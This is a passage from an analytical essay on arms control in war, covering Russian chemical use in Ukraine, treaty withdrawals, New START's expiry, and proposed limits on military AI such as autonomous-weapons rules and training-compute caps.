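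Russia denies using chemical weapons. Its representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the Telegram material "fabricated" and said the channel no longer existed (TASS, *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted*). He also accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin and riot-control agents, and said Russia had asked the OPCW for help in July 2025 (TASS, *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Ukraine denies using any riot-control agents in the war. The evidence against Russia, which includes repeated laboratory findings, grenades with Russian markings and drone wreckage, is considerably stronger than the public evidence for its counter-claims.

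Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions over chemical attacks, and in October 2026 the EU extended its sanctions framework until 2031. Russia has also lost support at the OPCW. In November it won only 46 votes for a seat on the Executive Council, down from 65 in 2023, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. None of this has forced Russia to give up chemical attacks, which it seems to find useful.

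### Why there have been no reported nerve-agent attacks

The German army moved from tear gas to chlorine within six months, and Italy from tear gas to mustard gas within weeks. Nobody has credibly reported a similar escalation to nerve agents in Ukraine after more than four years. Fear of retaliation in kind cannot easily explain this, because Ukraine has no declared chemical weapons. Assad used sarin against Syrian rebels, who also could not have retaliated in kind.

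Russia may lack the means for a large nerve-agent campaign. It declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them in 2017. A secret stock is possible, but mass attacks would require filled shells, protective equipment and trained crews, which are hard to hide. A lack of means explains the absence of small attacks less well. Ukraine cited a conclusion by five European governments that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned in Russian custody with epibatidine, a rare toxin. If they are right, Russia still has highly toxic chemicals, though attacking a trench would require a much larger quantity than poisoning one prisoner.

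Military value probably matters too. Devereaux argues that explosives usually serve a modern army better than gas, which fits a war in which Russia has plenty of bombs and drones. CS is an exception because it forces men out of cover cheaply and does not contaminate the trench for long. A nerve agent could kill the men in the trench, but it might also endanger the Russian troops who had to occupy it.

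Tear gas and sarin also differ in their likely political consequences. In March 2022 President Joe Biden said that NATO would respond if Russia used chemical weapons, and that the response would depend on how it used them. Russia's use of tear gas has so far led to sanctions and diplomatic protests. Sarin might have brought Ukraine more weapons or drawn NATO closer to the war, and could have embarrassed China and India, which buy Russian oil. Without Russian records, we cannot tell how much each reason mattered. But both Syria and Russia seem to have found that they could use chemicals with ordinary civilian or police uses and tolerate the consequences.

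### Leaving the treaties on mines and cluster munitions

Other states have lawfully left weapons bans because they feared a Russian attack. The 1997 mine treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. Russia never joined either treaty.

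| State | Treaty | Notice to the UN | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Mines (suspension) | July 2025 | Disputed |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine treaty because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their forces to be free to use any weapon that could help defend the border. Mines are particularly useful to a small country that needs to slow a larger invader until allies arrive. The treaty bound these states whatever Russia did, so they could not rely on it to keep the enemy they feared from using mines.

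The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross opposed the withdrawals. Critics pointed out that mines go on killing civilians for decades, and that a humanitarian rule is worth little if states drop it when war seems likely. The treaty still lets its parties defend themselves with anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

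Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, takes six months. If a state is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The 1929 convention on prisoners contained a similar safeguard. The rule stops a government from abandoning the ban in the middle of a war, but it also encourages a government that expects war to leave beforehand. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states could do so because they were at peace, but Ukraine was already at war and could not.

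Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty. President Volodymyr Zelensky had argued that Russia used mines without restraint, and the United States had already agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with mines. Several parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine can argue that the invasion fundamentally changed the conditions under which it joined, but this argument is legally weak because the drafters foresaw that a party might be at war and wrote a rule for that case.

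Lithuania, the first state to leave the cluster-munitions treaty, gave similar reasons, although it had no such weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined, so Lithuania was giving up a limit that most of its nearby allies did not share. Other parties regretted the decision and feared that more states would follow. Wan, Tefera and colleagues note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions, but argue that the treaty has made using them more damaging to a state's reputation.

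None of these states left the Chemical Weapons Convention, although they accuse Russia of violating it. Gas would add little to their defences, while mines and cluster munitions might add much more. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's observation that limits on weapons of modest military value last best.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was a capability limit. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year.

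New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but each side then stopped giving the other most of the required data. This ended verification three years before the limits expired.

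The treaty could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the two governments had done so in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues note that its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

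The war in Ukraine was one reason New START expired without a replacement. It made inspections politically difficult and gave Russia a reason to use the treaty as leverage. American leaders also wanted a future agreement to include China, which was expanding its nuclear forces and refused to join. When Japan left the naval treaties, its rivals had two years' notice, and battleships took years to build. The United States and Russia could load some of their stored warheads onto existing missiles much sooner.

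## What the record suggests for limits on AI in wartime

Governments could limit military AI in two ways. They could agree on rules for its use, such as requiring a human to order any nuclear launch or banning weapons that select human targets by themselves. They could also limit its capability by capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Rules on use resemble the Geneva Protocol and the submarine rules, while a cap on training would resemble the naval treaties. By late 2026 states had made a few loose promises about use but had not agreed on any cap.

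### Promises and talks on use

The United States and China have come closest to a restraint agreement on nuclear launch. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either country was doing so. In September 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, the US government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI.

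Keeping the 2024 promise requires little sacrifice, because a leader who lets a computer launch nuclear weapons gives up some of his own power. Each side may therefore keep it even if the other does not. But it covers only the final decision. Software could still detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject the advice.

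The incident channel could be more useful in a crisis, because it could help a government investigate before retaliating, as Germany did at Jaslo and Kassel. The government could ask its rival about a strange drone attack or cyberattack instead of hitting back immediately, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets using its sensors and a stored description of what to hit. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

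The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

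The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate for a binding instrument. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. That number is a poor guide to what would happen in a war, because some of the leading developers of these weapons objected in Geneva.

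Wan and colleagues propose leaving the consensus forum, as a group of states did in 2007 to negotiate the ban on cluster munitions. Those states committed to a goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The same method could probably produce a treaty on autonomous weapons within a few years. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster-munitions treaty, and Lithuania left it when it feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would give other frontline states a similar reason to withdraw.

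### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies use software that keeps a drone on course towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have also appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Outsiders can seldom tell from the wreckage how much of an attack a human directed.

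The United States used AI on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers almost nine months later, as *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) points out. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

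On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* summarises Bloomberg's findings and adds that the Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October.

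The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible in satellite images for years. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also had little time to check, because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening attack and the Pentagon had cut the staff working to protect civilians. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

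This reporting supports the claim that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, though it rests on officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. It does not show that an AI system chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express makes this distinction, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to hit. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the Ukrainian drone developer interviewed saw Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

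Minab therefore casts doubt on the most popular proposed rule on use, that a human must approve each attack. The Americans appear to have followed such a rule, and the school was still hit. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas had already argued that many of these systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the way complex parts interact, and that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate against them. A stricter rule might require recent images of every target and a minimum time for review. That would address what went wrong at Minab, but an enemy could not see whether American staff were obeying it.

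### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI developers restricted military use of their products before governments agreed on any limits, but OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, insisting on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and made an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. According to Livingstone, Claude was nevertheless part of Maven during the Iran war.

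A company's refusal can delay a military project or make it more expensive. But unlike a restraint agreement, a refusal doesn't require the enemy to give up anything, so the company's own government sees only a loss. The government can also turn to another supplier. Companies would have more leverage if their main competitors all refused the same uses, although their government could still compel them or build its own models.

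### A cap on training compute

A limit on AI capability would need something that inspectors can count. Most proposals choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lamberth and Scharre explain that compute is suitable because the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, few companies can afford them, and a small number of countries control the equipment for making the chips. The limit could survive some smuggling, since a violator would need a great many chips to benefit.

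The most detailed draft treaty of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (AI chips sold since 2022) into facilities open to monitoring. Inspectors would track the chips and check how they were used. Members would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

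In training, an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach the cap, so a hidden cluster below the monitoring threshold is not much of a threat. A data centre with 100,000 of the same chips would reach the cap in about seven hours. If states keep such centres for permitted work, monthly inspections cannot enforce the cap, and inspectors need instruments that continuously record what the chips are doing.

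Lamberth and Scharre see the same difficulty with inspecting the software in weapons. If the difference between a legal and an illegal weapon lies in its software, a state can update it after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build a missile. Monitoring devices could report every change, but armies update their software before a war for ordinary reasons, and a surge of reports then might convince a rival that the agreement had collapsed. States could instead build the permitted code into the hardware, where it would be much harder to change.

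Since October 2022, the United States has used broad export controls to restrict China's access to AI chips, seeking to deny a rival a capability without accepting any limit of its own in exchange. The controls also make a mutual cap harder to design. Suppose two states accept the same limit on training, but one owns five times as many chips. If both left the treaty, that state could complete a given training run in a fifth of the time. The weaker side would be less secure even though the treaty set equal limits, and Japan's admirals rejected the naval treaties over a smaller disparity.

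### How quickly a state could break out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lamberth and Scharre cite older estimates that it doubled every six months, or every ten months for the largest models. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a state that leaves a freeze and resumes that pace will have *g*ᵗ times as much compute after *t* years as one that keeps to the freeze.

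| Time after resuming | Fivefold growth a year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 5 times | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 24 months | 25 times | 16 times | 5.3 times |
| 48 months | 625 times | 256 times | 28 times |

Japan's rivals had almost seven years from when it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty to when it completed the *Yamato*, which took four years to build. In four years, a state that resumed fivefold growth a year in AI would be more than 600 times ahead of a rival that kept to a freeze.

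The rival would be unlikely to stay frozen for that long. If it noticed after three months and then grew at the same pace, it would remain behind by a factor of only 1.5. The table also assumes that the violator has to expand its data centres gradually, as companies did in the past, but a state that already had the chips could jump much further at once. At the rate given above, 100,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, some 300 times MIRI's cap. The number of chips in a country may therefore matter more to its rivals than the limit on any single training run.

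More compute does not bring a proportional gain in military power, and nobody knows how much advantage five times as much compute would give. Better methods also reduce the compute a model needs. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given standard in one image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If other kinds of AI improved at that rate, a model that needed ten times the permitted compute would fit under the cap after about 30 months. A fixed cap would allow steadily better models, so negotiators would have to lower it regularly or restrict research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

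These figures make the terms for leaving an AI treaty especially important. Suppose the treaty required twelve months' notice and a large training run took three months more. Rivals would have fifteen months to prepare, provided the departing state kept the rules and let inspectors stay. But the departing state could use that time to build data centres, unless the treaty also limited chips. Russia's suspension of New START is a discouraging precedent, because verification ended three years before the limits did.

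A suspension clause like the Washington treaty's could let one regional war release every major power from an AI treaty. But if the treaty bound states even during war, as the mine treaty does, threatened states would have a reason to leave before war began. Letting a threatened state raise its limit while monitoring continued would probably work better. Each side could then match what inspectors found its rival had done. The powers that used the naval escalator clause in 1938 had no such inspections and had to guess at the size of the *Yamato*.

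### Testing the historical conditions

Restraint in war has depended heavily on whether the victim can see a violation. Gas left burned patients and contaminated ground. An autonomous drone leaves much the same crater as a piloted one, and Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival could not observe the role of AI in nuclear command at all. The repeated game can show how much this matters. With the payoffs used there, a side that cheats once gains 1, and if the victim notices, it loses 2 in every later period. If the victim notices with probability *q*, restraint requires

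2*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

If the victim notices every violation, the agreement can hold when δ, the chance that the war continues for another period, is at least 1/3. That means an expected war length of at least one and a half periods. If the victim notices only one violation in ten, δ must be at least 5/6, which raises the minimum expected length to six periods. An agreement can therefore survive concealed violations, but only if the war is likely to be long.

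States could reduce this problem by regulating things they can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, rather than only those with forbidden software. That would have been easier before the war in Ukraine, where small armed drones became a basic weapon of both armies. Their more realistic example is a set of rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Captains can see whether an approaching ship keeps its distance, whatever software it uses.

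The ability to retaliate would encourage restraint between the United States and China more than it would protect weaker countries. Iran had nothing comparable to Maven in 2026, so it could not answer American targeting in kind, just as Ethiopia and China could not answer gas with gas. Between equals, software could even make retaliation easier, because a state with autonomous modes ready in its drones can switch them on within days, whereas Britain needed five months to answer German chlorine. But both armies would then go to war with the forbidden function already installed, and a hacker or an impatient commander might activate it.

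A cap on training is different because the first violator might gain too much. If a new model let a state disable its rival's data centres or weapons, the rival would have no chance to respond later. In the repeated game, no agreement survives this, however long the war is likely to last. If AI brings moderate advantages that a rival can copy, a lead of three months may be tolerable. Much of the disagreement over whether a cap could survive a war is about which of these is true. A government's belief about this would matter as much as the facts, just as it mattered that German experts wrongly believed the Allies had nerve agents.

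Most rules on how militaries use AI would be hard to sustain because they would restrict something useful in war. A ban on drones that can finish an attack without a pilot would favor whichever side was better at jamming the link between pilot and drone. Commanders also want faster targeting, and despite its disappointing results in Iran, they may conclude that they need better intelligence or more strikes rather than less AI. Agreement is most promising on uses that frighten even the side that has them, such as automatic nuclear launch.

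In Morrow's data, states kept rules best when only the high command could break them and worst when any soldier could. Central control is strong for nuclear launch and potentially strong for training frontier AI models, which takes place in a few large data centres owned by a handful of companies. It is weakest for drones, because thousands of small units operate them and some can change the settings themselves. If Morrow's pattern holds, a rule on drone autonomy would fare more like the protection of prisoners, which any soldier could violate, than like the gas ban.

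Legro's theory of organisational culture gives another reason for concern, because American commanders have built their planning around rapid AI targeting. If the theory is right, they will tend to treat an enemy's stray autonomous attack as deliberate and ask for their own restrictions to be lifted. Governments therefore have a better chance of agreeing on limits before a military use of AI becomes routine. Lamberth and Scharre similarly argue that pre-emptive bans are easier when armies do not yet rely on the weapon for defence.

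### How far the comparison holds

Sceptics argue that states never give up a technology that is central to their military power. The strongest support for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) comes from two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who studied past limits separately. Both treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important obstacle to regulating it. Watts also finds that weapons tend to be hard to control when armies have widely deployed them, or when they cause wounds that military hospitals already know how to treat. AI-guided weapons meet both descriptions, and the wounds are familiar because a bomb causes the same injuries whether a person or a machine selected the target.

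The submarine rules and the survival of nuclear weapons fit the sceptics' argument well. But the naval treaties count against it, because they limited battleships, the main measure of naval power in 1922, and mostly held for fourteen years. The sceptics have a stronger case about wartime, because the naval limits were never tested in war.

Scharre and Lamberth reject a general ban on military AI as unworkable but think that states could restrict particular applications. They point out that before the First World War, governments tried to limit gas shells, aircraft and submarines rather than ban the underlying technologies, such as chemistry and the internal combustion engine. Where those limits failed, they argue, it was because the rules did not suit the way the weapons worked in battle, and seldom because the weapons were hard to define. Leading powers met more than fifteen times between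 1868 and 1938 to discuss such limits, so a decade of talks on autonomous weapons is not unusually long.

Maas is also cautiously hopeful. He argues from the history of nuclear weapons that established norms can slow the spread of a technology and that organised groups of experts can help start arms control. Scientists had some of this influence over nuclear policy, but many AI experts work for companies that profit from further development and that their governments regard as national assets.

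Wan and colleagues are more pessimistic about verification. In their database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis, produced at a two-day event in April 2026, counts treaties but does not measure how well states obeyed them. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, yet no major power began a gas war with another in 1939–1945. Syria hid chemical weapons despite a large inspection system. The count is therefore better evidence of what governments will currently sign than of whether they will comply. An AI cap would need more intrusive monitoring than most agreements in the database, and states have almost stopped accepting such monitoring.

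AI models differ most from earlier weapons in how easily they can be copied. A state that broke the gas ban needed factories, filled shells and trained crews, and it used up its stock by firing it. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost, and running it takes far less compute than training it did. Open versions of two well-known models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and Meta's LLaMA leaked online despite the company's attempt to limit access (Lamberth and Scharre). A cap on training would therefore not limit models that already exist. States could not scrap those models as they scrapped battleships, because no inspector can prove that the last copy is gone.

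AI also serves so many civilian purposes that a rule has to distinguish between uses of the same product. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does this for chlorine, and the ban on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to blind rather than lasers of a certain power. But investigators can find chlorine in a victim or a bomb, whereas a model used to plan supermarket deliveries might be used to plan air strikes the next day without leaving any trace that outsiders could test.

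Finally, AI can improve greatly during a war. Gas changed from chlorine to mustard gas in a little over two years, and each side needed months to copy the other's new agents. Software engineers can change a drone's targeting program in days, using data from the previous week's battles. If negotiators define a forbidden system by its technical features, it may be obsolete before the treaty enters into force. It would be better to define the system by what it does, such as attacking people whom no human chose as targets, though outsiders would again have difficulty seeing who made the choice.
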